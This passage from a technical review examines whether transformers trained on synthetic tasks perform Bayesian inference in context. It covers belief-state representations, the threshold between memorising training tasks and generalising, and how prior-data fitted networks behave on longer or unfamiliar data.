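A correct variance would rule out only the simplest form of the gradient-descent account, because a second run of the same algorithm can compute it. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, show how for Gaussian processes. Let G hold the prior covariances between the function's values at the context inputs, k their covariances with its value at the query, v the prior variance at the query, and σ² the noise variance. The exact forecast is normal with

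mean = kᵀ(G + σ²I)⁻¹y and variance = v + σ² − kᵀ(G + σ²I)⁻¹k

Both formulas contain the same inverse, which is multiplied by y in the mean and by k in the variance. For the insects, every entry of G and k is 9 and σ² is 4, so the mean is 9 × 13/31 = 3.8 and the variance is 9 + 4 − 243/31 = 5.2.

In the construction, each attention layer takes one step of an iterative method that solves both problems in parallel. A feed-forward network then turns the mean μ and variance s into a bar chart like those PFNs output. This works because the logarithm of a normal density at y is μy/s − y²/(2s) plus a constant. The network computes μ/s and −1/(2s), multiplies them by each bar's midpoint and squared midpoint respectively, and adds the results. It then applies a softmax, which removes the constant. The error from the iterative method shrinks exponentially with the number of layers, and the error from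 the bars is inversely proportional to their number.

Kang and colleagues trained networks with 2 to 32 layers and found that accuracy improved with depth and the number of bars. Networks trained on 64 to 128 examples failed outside that range unless each attention layer divided its weights by their sum. Kang and colleagues explain that the largest stable step size shrinks as the context grows, so a step tuned to short contexts can make the method diverge on long ones. Dividing the weights by their sum makes the largest stable step size independent of the number of examples.

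These networks are weaker evidence for the construction than they seem, because Kang and colleagues forced the network weights to keep the construction's pattern of zeros. They acknowledge that their proofs do not show ordinary PFN training finds the same mechanism. They leave mixtures for later work, but suggest that separate attention heads could handle the components while another module computes the mixture weights.

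### Counting, then applying the prior

For coins and Markov chains, Feder and Urbanke propose a different division of labour, in which attention selects the relevant positions and accumulates counts, and the feed-forward network learns the rule for turning counts into a forecast. Only this rule depends on the prior. After three heads in four flips, the Bayesian forecast of heads is 0.667 under a uniform prior and 0.765 for the box of 0.8 and 0.2 coins. Feder and Urbanke's two coin transformers learned these different rules.

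Averaging loses the number of items, but a token at the start of the sequence lets the network recover it. Suppose that the current symbol has occurred four times before, followed three times by B and once by C. If a head gives equal weight to these four positions and to the start token, B receives 3/5 of the weight, C 1/5 and the start token 1/5. The network can work out from the start token's share that there were four matches.

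Feder and Urbanke support this proposal with a construction and with the networks' outputs. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) provides more direct evidence by examining the attention patterns of two-layer transformers trained on Markov chains. The first layer copies information about preceding symbols to each position, and the second attends to earlier positions with a similar recent history. When similar histories have related continuations in the data, the second layer also gives some weight to partial matches, as a Bayesian would when exact matches are few.

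In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026), attention has an even smaller role. Across 45 trained models, only one of the two attention layers had a function, and its weights depended only on position. The individual token vectors already contained the evidence, and attention averaged it, which works as well as summing when there are two pieces of evidence.

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) disables attention heads one at a time in small transformers that closely track exact posteriors. Disabling one head in the first layer did the most damage, while many later heads were partly redundant. This shows that this head is necessary, but not what it computes. Attention weights are positive and sum to one, as posterior probabilities do, but *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) warns that this resemblance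 doesn't show that they are posterior probabilities. In the Markov example, the weights are spread over positions, not over hypotheses about the source.

### Reading the posterior from the activations

If a network represents a posterior, we should be able to find it. Most work on this uses hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state determines the probabilities of the next symbol and changes as symbols appear. The coin box is the special case where the state (which coin it is) never changes. The posterior over the hidden state is called the belief state. If the current belief is a row of probabilities η, and T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probabilities of emitting symbol x while moving from one state to another, then by Bayes' rule the new belief after seeing x is ηT⁽ˣ⁾ divided by the sum of its entries.

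*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a source that repeatedly emits a 0, a 1 and then a random bit. An observer who starts without knowing the position in the cycle and sees 0 then 1 can be certain that the random bit is next. After 1 then 0, the next bit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next bit therefore has a 50 per cent chance of being 0 in both cases, but the bit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 25 per cent chance of being 0 in the second. A network that did not distinguish the two cases would predict worse one step later.

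They trained small transformers on two other sources and used linear regression to map the activations to the exact belief states. For a source with three hidden states, the belief states form a fractal, and a linear map from the final layer's activations reproduced it. The map also worked on held-out data, but failed when they shuffled which belief belonged to which input. The other source has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-symbol forecast. Distances between the true beliefs explained 95 per cent of the variation in distances between the network's representations, compared with 31 per cent for distances between next-symbol forecasts. For this source, the regression recovered the beliefs only when it used all layers together.

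Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses these beliefs or how it updates them. They also mention a hand-built transformer that solves the second problem perfectly without a linear representation, so the problem does not require linearity, which results from training. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), the language model Llama 3.2 infers the mean and spread of a list of numbers, and its activations lie on a surface that a linear description may not capture well.

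Bayes' rule updates beliefs one symbol at a time, while attention processes all positions in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that attention starts from the prior and adds a separate correction for each earlier symbol, as if that symbol were the only evidence. In the two-coin box, seeing heads once raises the probability of the 0.8 coin from 0.5 to 0.8, a correction of 0.3. Seeing heads twice would then give 1.1, which is not a valid probability, whereas Bayes' rule gives 0.94. The feed-forward network has to fix such errors, and in the trained transformers the activations matched the true belief states only after that network. Piotrowski and colleagues derived the attention weights and value vectors from this theory in advance, and the trained ones matched closely.

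### Changing the posterior

Interventions provide the evidence that Shai and colleagues lacked. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on pairs of processes that respond to each other's outputs. The exact posterior is then the product of two beliefs, one about each process. For beliefs over 3 and 9 states, storing them separately takes 2 + 8 = 10 numbers, compared with 26 for a general joint distribution. The transformers kept the two beliefs in separate parts of the residual stream, and linear maps recovered them with an R² of at least 0.992.

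Ehrlich and colleagues then replaced one belief with the belief from a different sequence and left the other unchanged. This closed about 98 per cent of the gap between the original forecast and the Bayesian forecast for the new combination. Partial replacements gave intermediate forecasts. The method did not work for every process they tried.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, ran similar tests on six open language models not trained for the task. The prompts were sequences of 20,000 symbols from 40 hidden Markov models, so each language model had to infer both the source and its current state. Linear maps recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. These values somewhat overstate the evidence, because linear maps also did surprisingly well on sequences with only short-range structure, but R² was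 higher on the real sequences for most sources.

When Balcells and colleagues inserted a different belief at the last ten positions, the forecasts moved towards those the new belief implies, which did not happen with a random belief. However, the next-symbol forecast is a linear function of the belief, so inserting a belief also inserts a forecast. To separate the two, they changed the belief in a direction that does not alter the next-symbol forecast. Later layers carried the change forward, but whether it affects predictions of later symbols is unresolved. Ehrlich and colleagues also scored next-symbol forecasts, so their result leaves a similar question open.

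*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) proposes a stricter standard. It requires that a candidate internal state also reproduce how the source moves between states on new data, and that changing it have the specific effect the theory predicts. For the source that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit, one such test would replace the belief after 0 then 1 with the belief after 1 then 0. The forecast for the next bit should stay at 0.5, and the predicted probability that the following bit is 0 should fall from 1 to 0.25.

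## Which prior does a network follow when it was trained on a finite set of tasks?

A network trained on a few tasks predicts as if no other tasks existed. With enough tasks, it predicts as if its prior were the whole distribution the tasks came from, even though this gives a higher training loss. The switch depends on how long the network trains, how large it is and how quickly it learns each solution. Some networks generalise to new tasks for a while and then lose the ability.

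### The optimum for a finite list

As in the earlier case of ten reused coins, a Bayesian predictor that gives zero probability to every task outside a finite list achieves the lowest possible training loss on that list. In the regression example from the previous section, the weight w is either 1 or −1 and the noise variance is 1. If a new task has a weight of 3, ten examples with input 1 might have an average output of 3. A predictor whose prior contains only the two listed weights then estimates w as tanh(30), which is almost exactly 1. Ridge regression, which assumes a normal prior with the same variance, gives 30/11, or about 2.7. More examples cannot help the first predictor, because its estimate always lies between −1 and 1.

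Researchers call the first the memorising predictor and the second the generalising predictor. The memorising predictor stores the list of tasks, not the training data, so it also works on new data from a listed task.

### The task-diversity threshold

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested which of the two priors a transformer learns. The researchers drew a fixed list of M weight vectors from a standard normal distribution in 8 dimensions. Each training sequence had 16 examples, generated from one vector in the list with new inputs and new noise of variance 0.25. An eight-layer transformer predicted each output from the examples before it. In the standard run, it trained with squared loss on 128 million sequences.

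The memorising predictor estimates the weights as an average over the list,

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, where pᵢ = exp(−Sᵢ/2σ²) / Σₗ exp(−Sₗ/2σ²) and Sᵢ = Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢᵀxⱼ)²

Here Sᵢ is the squared error of listed task i on the context, and pᵢ is the task's posterior probability. The generalising predictor is ridge regression with a penalty of σ² = 0.25, and it does not depend on the list.

With up to about 2⁶ = 64 tasks, the transformer closely matched the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. To test the effect of more training, Raventós and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the number of sequences while keeping each list of tasks the same. With up to 2¹⁴ = 16,384 tasks, the extra data favoured memorising, as we would expect with more data per task. With 2¹⁵ = 32,768 tasks or more, it moved the transformer closer to ridge regression on both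 listed and new tasks.

Above this threshold, the transformer has a higher training loss than the memorising predictor, which is the only predictor that attains the minimum. The list of tasks is still too sparse to stand in for the normal distribution. With 2¹⁵ tasks, the memorising predictor is much worse than ridge regression on new tasks, while the transformer is about as good as ridge regression. The threshold also grows slowly with the number of dimensions, from roughly 2¹⁴ in 8 dimensions to 2¹⁵ in 16 and 2¹⁶ in 32, whereas the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially.

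Prior-data fitted networks largely avoid the problem because their training program draws a new task for every dataset, but they still train on only finitely many tasks. Yan and colleagues prove that a transformer can match the accuracy of the posterior mean for most data sources if the number of training datasets grows at least as fast as the square of the prior's complexity, up to logarithmic factors. Guaranteeing this accuracy for one fixed source requires exponentially many training datasets.

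### Underfitting, blurred memory and model size

Raventós and colleagues tested whether transformers above the threshold would also move away from ridge regression if trained for longer. They used a smaller, four-layer transformer, whose threshold is about 2¹¹·⁵ tasks, or 2,900. With up to 2¹⁰ tasks, its predictions first approached ridge regression and then moved away, and the training step at which they turned grew in proportion to M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks. If that trend continued, the turn for 2¹² tasks would come only about twice as late as for 2¹⁰. Yet in runs of 2 million steps with 2¹² or more tasks, the transformer kept approaching ridge regression to the end. This is good evidence against a simple delay, but it cannot rule out a turn after longer training, especially because the learning rate fell to zero by the end of each run.

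Another possibility is that the transformer stores the list of training tasks imprecisely. To test this, they replaced each listed task in the memorising predictor's prior with a small normal distribution around it, and chose the width that gave the best results on new tasks. With 2¹³ or more training tasks, the transformer still did better than this blurred predictor.

Weight decay, which penalises large network weights during training, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions above it less accurate. Widening or deepening the small transformer raised its threshold, so the larger versions needed a longer list of tasks before they generalised, but widening the eight-layer model made no difference. When the listed task weights came from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal one, the threshold was again between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks.

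### In-context learning that fades

A network that has learned to use its context may later stop doing so. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained twelve-layer transformers to label images of handwritten characters from 1,600 classes. Each sequence contained eight labelled images and an unlabelled one. Three of the labelled images came from the same class as the unlabelled one, so the network could copy their label. Each class also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead store the labels in its weights.

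They separated the two strategies by testing the network on sequences with two classes, randomly labelled 0 and 1. Stored labels don't help on these sequences, so only the context can raise accuracy above 50 per cent. Accuracy on this test rose early in training and then fell, while the training loss kept decreasing. An earlier study missed the decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak. Most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps.

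Training on more classes raised the peak and slowed the decline, while adding layers had no consistent effect. A moderate penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the decline entirely, at least within the length of these runs. Singh and colleagues infer that copying from the context needs smaller weights than storing the labels, which would also explain why weight decay lowered the threshold in regression. The penalty helped when they applied it to the feed-forward layers, where earlier work located stored facts, but not when they applied it only to attention. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds that the loss on new tasks similarly depends on the number of training tasks, rising during training if there are few and falling steadily if there are many.

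### Loss against complexity

The title of Raventós and colleagues' paper calls the behaviour above the threshold "non-Bayesian". This is correct relative to the training list, because the network departs from the Bayesian predictor for that list. But it moves to ridge regression, which is the Bayesian predictor for a normal prior. Their conclusion is narrower than the title and rules out only Bayesian inference with the training list as the prior.

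Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, argue that training itself resembles Bayesian inference, with the two predictors as its hypotheses. A simpler predictor has a higher prior probability, and training data then favour whichever predictor has the lower loss. After N training steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

γN^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 · (C₁^β − C₂^β)

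ΔL is the average loss of the generalising predictor minus that of the memorising one. C₁ and C₂ are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors. Each is estimated as the size in bits of the predictor's compressed code and stored data. A longer list of training tasks raises C₁ but not C₂. α, β and γ are fitted constants, and when α is positive, each further step adds less evidence than the one before. The network should average the two predictors' forecasts, weighted by these odds.

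Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. As N grows, the loss term becomes larger than the complexity term and the network memorises. If α were 0.5, doubling the complexity term would quadruple the N at which this switch happens.

They tested the formula on regression, classifying noisy random vectors and predicting draws from urns, with lists of 4 to 4,096 tasks. For each combination of network width, context length and number of dimensions, they fitted the three constants to 80 per cent of the conditions and kept the rest for testing. Across the 72 combinations, the formula predicted the transformers' outputs very well, with an average R² of 0.97 in regression. Wider networks memorised more, which the formula reflected with a smaller β. In the urn task, the time to the switch grew faster than the number of tasks, as predicted, but the last two switches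 came later than the formula implied.

Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute that networks above the threshold only become more like ridge regression. In their own regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks approached both ridge regression and the memorising predictor, but they approached the memorising predictor faster. They expect that the networks would eventually move away from ridge regression. This is an extrapolation, because the distance to ridge regression kept falling during the runs, as it had in the earlier experiments.

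*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) applies the same trade-off to learning more generally. A learner keeps the simpler predictor until the more complex one saves more bits in encoding the data than its longer description adds. With little data, the simplest predictor may rely on a misleading shortcut, so a preference for simplicity does not always help a network generalise.

### Predicting the switch without fitted constants

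*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* derives the timing from the data alone. Each training document contains T symbols drawn from one of D topics, and a topic is a list of probabilities for K symbols. The generalising predictor adds one to each symbol's count, as in Laplace's rule. The memorising predictor must know all D(K − 1) free probabilities. For an ideal Bayesian learner that has to estimate them from N documents, the average excess loss per symbol is approximately

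D(K − 1) / (2NT)

With 512 topics, 32 symbols and documents of 128 symbols, this falls to 0.01 nats after about 6,200 documents. The amount of data needed to learn the generalising rule does not depend on the number of topics, so with many topics the network learns that rule first. Trained transformers specialised on the predicted scale and at the predicted rate, and the predictions used no constants fitted to the transformers' behaviour.

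This theory does not explain why a network should pass through the general rule on its way to memorising. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) offers an explanation using kernel regression, which learns how to weight a fixed set of features but cannot develop new ones. Kernel regression learns simple polynomial parts of a function before complicated ones. In the example with weights 1 and −1, the memorising predictor after one example is tanh(y). Its best straight-line approximation on data from this list is y/2, which is the ridge prediction. This approximation depends only on the mean and variance of the listed weights, while the curved part depends on finer details of the list. A learner that fits the straight-line part first will therefore generalise before it memorises.

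On this account, generalising to new tasks is a form of underfitting. The theory matched kernel regression with 16 tasks in 5 dimensions on up to 50,000 training sequences. Turnbull and Simon also trained transformers on task lists of a fixed length, after removing the lists' higher-order statistics to bring them closer to a normal distribution. This substantially delayed memorisation. They conclude that the shape of the list matters rather than its length, although longer random lists are usually closer to normal too.

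*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) reports that adding training tasks narrowed the gap between training tasks and new tasks for both a kernel method and a network that learns features. The kernel method lost accuracy on the training tasks, while the feature-learning network mostly gained accuracy on new ones.

### A race and a storage limit

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) looked inside the network for the cause of the switch. They trained two-layer transformers on lists of ten-state Markov chains and found two thresholds.

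At first, every network predicts from the frequencies of single symbols. A network trained on fewer than about 94 chains goes on to memorise them. With more chains, it suddenly learns to count which symbol follows which, and this works on new chains. The outcome depends on which of two circuits predicts better early on, because that circuit gains influence over the output and the other then receives a weaker training signal. To test this explanation, Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of one attention pattern that the general solution needs, without changing what the network could represent, and the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by giving the network the identity of the current chain, the threshold rose tenfold.

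The second threshold is at about 7,000 chains. Between the two thresholds, the network generalises at first and then memorises. The generalising period is proportional to (7,000 − M)⁻², where M is the number of chains, so it is 25 times as long with 6,300 chains as with 3,500. Above 7,000, the researchers expect the network never to memorise, because it cannot reliably store the chains. They got the 7,000 figure by extrapolating this curve, and a separate count of how many chains the networks had memorised gave a consistent estimate.

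In the memorising networks, the second attention layer combines evidence from the whole sequence into a vector that represents the posterior over the training chains. When the researchers replaced this vector with one from a sequence generated by a different chain, the network predicted with that chain's probabilities.

### Can the Bayesian reply be refuted?

A network's choice between two predictors cannot refute the general claim that it is Bayesian under some prior. If the network generalises, we can say that the prior strongly favoured generalising, and if it memorises, that the data overcame the prior. We can test the claim only if we specify the prior in advance.

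The most obvious prior, which gives a predictor that takes b bits to describe a probability proportional to 2^−b, does not explain the regression experiment with 2¹⁵ tasks if every training sequence counts fully as evidence. The memorising predictor has to store a list of 262,144 numbers, or about 8.4 million bits at 32 bits each. By the bound derived earlier, not knowing which listed task is current adds at most 15 bits to its log loss on a sequence. Under the normal prior, not knowing the weights adds about 22 bits on average. Memorising therefore saves at least 7 bits per sequence, which makes up for the length of the list after about 1.2 million sequences. The transformer trained on 128 million sequences and still predicted like ridge regression. Complexity alone could explain this only if each stored number counted as more than 3,000 bits.

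Wurgaft and colleagues' formula avoids this result because α reduces the weight of later evidence. When they removed α, the formula predicted memorisation much too early. They justify the discount by noting that a network's loss falls ever more slowly as training continues. Bayes' rule contains no such discount, so their account is Bayesian only with an added rule for how inefficiently the network uses data.

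Unlike the general claim, this account makes predictions that can be wrong, and some of them are. In three classification settings, the networks memorised short lists even though the two predictors' compressed code was about equally long. The formula fit well only after the researchers multiplied the generalising predictor's size by five. With a constant learning rate, some networks also stopped partway between the two predictors, although the formula predicts a complete switch. Lowering the learning rate during training helped, but in one regression setting the improvement disappeared when the initial warm-up lasted 5,000 steps instead of 500.

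The race between circuits is even harder to reconcile with this account. Near the threshold of 94 chains, 64 networks trained on the same distribution from different random starts split into two groups, one that soon learned the general solution and one that never did. If networks followed a posterior average, each would blend the two solutions. Treating each network as a single random draw from the posterior would explain the split. But slowing one circuit moved the threshold even though the data and architecture stayed the same, so the prior would also have to account for how fast each part of the network learns.

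## What happens when the data differ from the training tasks?

A trained network can predict badly on unfamiliar data for two reasons. The training prior may be wrong for the new task, in which case an exact Bayesian predictor with the same prior would also do badly. Or the network's predictions may differ from the exact predictor's because training included few or no similar inputs. More context often corrects for a wrong prior, but a context longer than any in training can make the network's predictions differ even more from the exact predictor's.

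### Telling the two failures apart

Suppose a network has learned to estimate the mean length of an insect species from three specimens, under the earlier prior with a mean of 10 cm and a standard deviation of 3 cm. A biologist then measures three specimens of a giant species whose true mean is 30 cm. The specimens also average 30 cm, but the network estimates 22 cm.

To find the cause, the biologist can apply Bayes' rule with the training prior, which gives 27.4 cm. The prior therefore accounts for 2.6 cm of the 8 cm error, and the network for the other 5.4 cm. An average this high occurs about once in four billion training tasks, so training has almost no influence on what the network does with it. Twelve specimens with the same average would bring the exact estimate to 29.3 cm, but the network's estimate might not improve.

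Log loss splits in the same way. A network's regret is the exact Bayesian predictor's regret plus the network's gap to that predictor. The gap cannot be negative on data from the training prior, but it can be on other data. For the coin of bias 0.4, for example, the transformer's forecasts were better than the Bayesian ones. In Feder and Urbanke's test with shuffled labels, the exact predictor's regret made up nearly all of the network's regret.

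More data cannot correct a prior that rules out the truth. *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) shows that, under certain conditions, Bayesian forecasts based on such a prior converge to those of the closest task it allows, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. When the true bias is 0.4, the exact predictor for the 0.2 and 0.8 coins therefore settles on 0.2, which has a regret of 0.151 bits per flip, compared with 0.551 for 0.8. Further flips do not reduce that regret of 0.151 bits per flip.

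For tables, the closest task may not be the one that predicts the labels best. The standard theory of PFNs assumes that the prior draws the distribution of the features (the input columns) independently of the rule that produces the labels. Nagler took the first PFNs to satisfy this assumption, but *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues, 2026) shows that common PFN priors violate it even in simple settings. The features then carry information about the labelling rule, which lets a PFN learn from rows without labels. This dependence can also make predictions worse if the prior excludes the true distribution. Suppose one task in the prior diverges from the real data by 0.1 bits per row in its features and 0.3 in its labels, and another by 0.5 and 0.05. The posterior concentrates on the first because its total divergence is smaller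 (0.4 against 0.55), although the second predicts the labels much better.

With a prior like TabPFN's, any check on the network has to be indirect. If separately trained networks disagree about a dataset, as Hülskamp and colleagues sometimes found, at least one must differ from the exact answer. Agreement is less conclusive, because the networks may share an error.

*BayesFlow 2* (2026) describes a software library for amortised inference that can flag a real dataset if its learned summary looks unusual compared with those of the simulations. If the likelihood has a known formula, the user can then try to correct the result by importance sampling, which gives more weight to the network's posterior samples that are more probable under the exact posterior than under the network's approximation. For the giant insects, this could move the estimate from 22 cm towards 27.4 cm. The estimate could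 not reach 30 cm, because importance sampling corrects the network's error but does not change the prior.

### Longer sequences

Genewein and colleagues trained networks on 256-symbol binary sequences with unmarked switches, then tested them on sequences of up to 4,096 symbols. Every kind of network fell further behind the exact partition-tree algorithm as the sequences grew, but the gap widened least for LSTMs. Predictions still stayed reasonably good, and the recurrent networks' internal states did not break down. More training would not necessarily have helped. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) points to growing evidence that model size and the number of training examples often do not determine whether a network can handle longer inputs.

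Part of the decline occurs because the prior changes with sequence length. With 256 symbols, the partition-tree prior puts a switch after symbol 128 with probability 1/2. With 4,096 symbols, a switch there also requires switches after symbols 2,048, 1,024, 512 and 256, so its probability is 1/32. A network trained on the short sequences therefore overestimates the probability of a switch at that point in the long ones.

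Genewein and colleagues compared networks trained on sequences of 32 symbols with networks trained on the same length they were tested on. The networks trained on 32 symbols did worse on both shorter and longer sequences. Shorter sequences contain no unfamiliar positions, so the changed prior is the likely cause there. Longer sequences involve both unfamiliar positions and a changed prior, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

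### When extra data count for less

Cannella, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Universal priors*, explain why some networks nevertheless work well beyond their training length. We can picture their problem as an insurer's. Each of n drivers has an accident rate between 0 and A, drawn from an unknown population G, and the number of accidents each driver had last year follows a Poisson distribution with that rate. The insurer wants to estimate every driver's rate. If G were known, the best estimate for a driver with x accidents would be the posterior mean,

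(x + 1) f(x + 1) / f(x)

where f(x) is the probability that a randomly chosen driver has x accidents. If 20 per cent of drivers have one accident and 5 per cent have two, the estimate for a driver with one accident is 2 × 0.05/0.20 = 0.5.

Here the population G is the task. The training program picks a small number of rates at random between 0 and A, gives each a random share of the population, and generates n drivers. A transformer then learns to estimate their rates with squared loss. Real populations need not look like this, and a continuous one never occurs in training. Yet Cannella and colleagues prove that, for every G on this range, the exact Bayesian predictor under the training prior has an expected squared error at most

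C log³n / (n (log log n)²)

above that of someone who knows G, where C is a constant that depends on A. No method can improve on this worst case by more than a factor of about log n. The prior is wrong but does little harm, because it gives enough probability to populations that produce nearly the same accident counts as the true one. The posterior can then concentrate on those. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) similarly finds that the training distribution determines how fast the posterior concentrates on the true task.

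That result assumes the same number of drivers in training and use. The extension to larger numbers relies on a property of transformers without position codes or a causal mask, which is the rule that each position can attend only to earlier ones. Such a transformer computes each driver's estimate from that driver's count and the proportions of all the counts, so listing every driver twice changes nothing. If it trained on n drivers and now receives a larger number m, its estimates are the same as for n drivers with those proportions. This amounts to using the posterior

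p(G | x) ∝ p(G) · (∏ᵢ f_G(xᵢ))^(n/m)

in which each observation counts as only n/m of an observation.

A coin network of this kind, trained on 100 flips under a uniform prior, would treat 300 heads in 400 flips as 75 heads in 100. Its forecast would be 76/102 = 0.745 instead of 301/402 = 0.749, which hardly matters. But the implied posterior over the coin's bias would have a standard deviation of 0.043 instead of 0.022.

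The theorem for longer inputs bounds the excess error by

(C log m / log log m) · (log m / (m log log m) + r²)

where r² is about 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. The first term in the bracket shrinks as m grows and the second does not. The guarantee therefore stops improving at about 1/n, while an exact Bayesian predictor for m drivers would reach about 1/m.

Cannella and colleagues trained a transformer on 512 drivers at a time, with rates up to 50, and tested it on populations from two other families. With 512 drivers, its excess error was lower than that of a strong conventional method that estimates G by maximum likelihood. Its error kept falling with more drivers, though the improvement could level off for large m, as the theorem suggests.

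A second experiment tested the explanation. The training prior contained only two possible populations, so the researchers could compute the exact answer for any power of the likelihood. For each combination of training and test lengths, the transformer's outputs were closest to the answer with a power of about n/m. An exact Bayesian predictor would use a power of 1, so the network departs from Bayes' rule by about the amount the theory predicts.

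This fits the results for the regression networks of Kang and colleagues, which handled context lengths not used in training only when attention computed averages. The explanation does not cover the switching sequences, where the order of the symbols matters, not just their proportions.

Statisticians sometimes weaken the likelihood on purpose, because a posterior that updates more slowly is less sensitive to a wrong model. *Amortized Simulation-Based Inference in Generalized Bayes via Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) trains networks to output such posteriors for a range of powers of the likelihood, and warns users not to mistake them for full Bayesian posteriors. A transformer that receives too much data also weakens the likelihood, but its output doesn't show by how much.

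### Larger tables

The first TabPFN trained on tables with at most about 1,000 rows, yet its predictions kept improving on larger ones. Nagler argues that Bayesian theory cannot explain this, because nothing in training makes the network match a posterior predictive distribution at those larger sizes. The alternative is to treat the trained network as a fixed statistical formula whose many settings were tuned in advance. Its error then combines variance, which is how much the prediction changes from one random dataset to another, and bias, which is the gap between the average prediction and the truth.

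The variance depends on how much a single example can change the prediction. Suppose replacing one of n examples changes the prediction by at most L/nˢ, for constants L and s. Nagler proves that the prediction then lies, with high probability, within roughly n^(1/2 − s) of its average. The effects of n independent examples partly cancel, so their sum is roughly √n times the size of a single effect rather than n times. The variance therefore vanishes as n grows if s is greater than 1/2.

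A one-layer transformer with bounded weights and inputs has s = 1, whatever values the weights take. Its attention weights sum to one, so each example's share shrinks like 1/n. A hundred times as much data then reduces the random part of the error about tenfold, even if the network learned nothing useful in training.

The bias is harder to remove. If two data sources have the same label probabilities near the query but different ones elsewhere, a predictor whose bias vanishes for both must make the same prediction for both in the limit, so the labels of distant examples cannot affect that prediction. Nagler proves that if the bias vanishes for every source in a rich enough class, we can replace the labels of all but the nearby examples almost arbitrarily without changing the limiting prediction.

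A local average with a fixed window can stay biased however much data it has. Suppose the probability of a positive label is 0.2 + x², and we estimate it at x = 0 by averaging the labels of evenly spread examples between −0.5 and 0.5. As the number of examples grows, the estimate tends to 0.283, while the true value is 0.2. Halving the width of the window reduces the bias from 0.083 to 0.021, so an average whose window shrinks slowly as the data grow can remove both bias and variance. Softmax attention gives more weight to similar examples, but dissimilar ones always keep some influence, and extra data do not narrow its window.

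Nagler tested these predictions on the first TabPFN, using 500 simulated datasets in which the label probability followed a sine wave over the sum of five features. The variance fell in proportion to 1/n, but the bias stopped falling at about 1,000 rows. When Nagler gave TabPFN only the rows nearest to each query, about 22 out of 1,000 or 60 out of 10,000, the bias kept falling, though the variance was slightly higher.

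The bias stopped falling at about the largest size used in training, and changing only the input reduced it further. Both facts suggest that the plateau comes mainly from the network, although a wrong prior could in principle also cause one. The test covers one function and one early model. The theorem about attention covers a single layer, though Nagler thinks it probably extends to deeper networks.

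### Supplying the prior as data

When the error comes from the prior, one remedy is the kind of network suggested earlier, which takes a prior as part of its input. According to *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, some existing networks accept a prior over hidden quantities as a histogram or a mixture of normal distributions. In the paper's own method, the user instead puts datasets from related tasks before the current one, and the network infers the prior from them. For the insects, this would mean giving the network measurements from twenty other species of the same region before those from the three new specimens.

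Each training episode draws the settings of a prior, such as its mean, and then draws 21 tasks from that prior. The prefix contains 50 examples from each of the first 20 tasks, with markers between the datasets. The loss covers only the predictions for the last task. The tasks are linear or logistic regressions with eight inputs, and the network is a small eight-layer transformer.

For linear regression, the network's forecasts nearly matched those of a Markov chain Monte Carlo sampler for the full hierarchical model, which also had to infer the prior from the prefix. A network without a prefix did worse, especially with little data from the current task. Another test checked whether the network was pooling all the examples as if they came from one task. In the insect example, pooling would pull every estimate close to the average of the other species. The network's forecasts were much closer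 to Bayesian forecasts made with the true prior than to those made by pooling the data.

The hierarchical sampler uses the same training distribution as the network, so comparing them distinguishes the two kinds of failure. The table gives the divergence, multiplied by 1,000, from the forecasts of a Bayesian who knows the true prior.

| Test | Hierarchical sampler | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Prior mean of 8, within the training range | 1.6 | 1.3 |
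| Prior mean of 10, outside it | 5.6 | 3.7 |
| 10 related datasets, within the training range | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 20 related datasets, outside it | 2.2 | 32 |

When the prior mean lies outside the training range, both the sampler and the network get worse, as a wrong prior would cause. When the prefix is too long, only the network fails, and the sampler's forecasts stay accurate. A network trained with exactly twenty datasets had a divergence of about 5, so twenty are not too many in themselves. The network sometimes does slightly better than the sampler, probably because the sampler uses a finite number of samples.

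Results were similar for heavy-tailed priors, which occasionally produce extreme tasks. Networks trained only on light-tailed priors worked on moderately heavy-tailed ones but failed when the tails were so heavy that the variance is undefined. The sampler failed in almost the same cases, so the training distribution was again the cause.

The network's main advantage is speed. One test used a prior that twists a normal distribution into a spiral, with a mean outside the training range. The network reached a divergence of 0.262 in 0.006 seconds, while the sampler took about 22 minutes to reach 0.264. The network was about 200,000 times faster, not counting its training.

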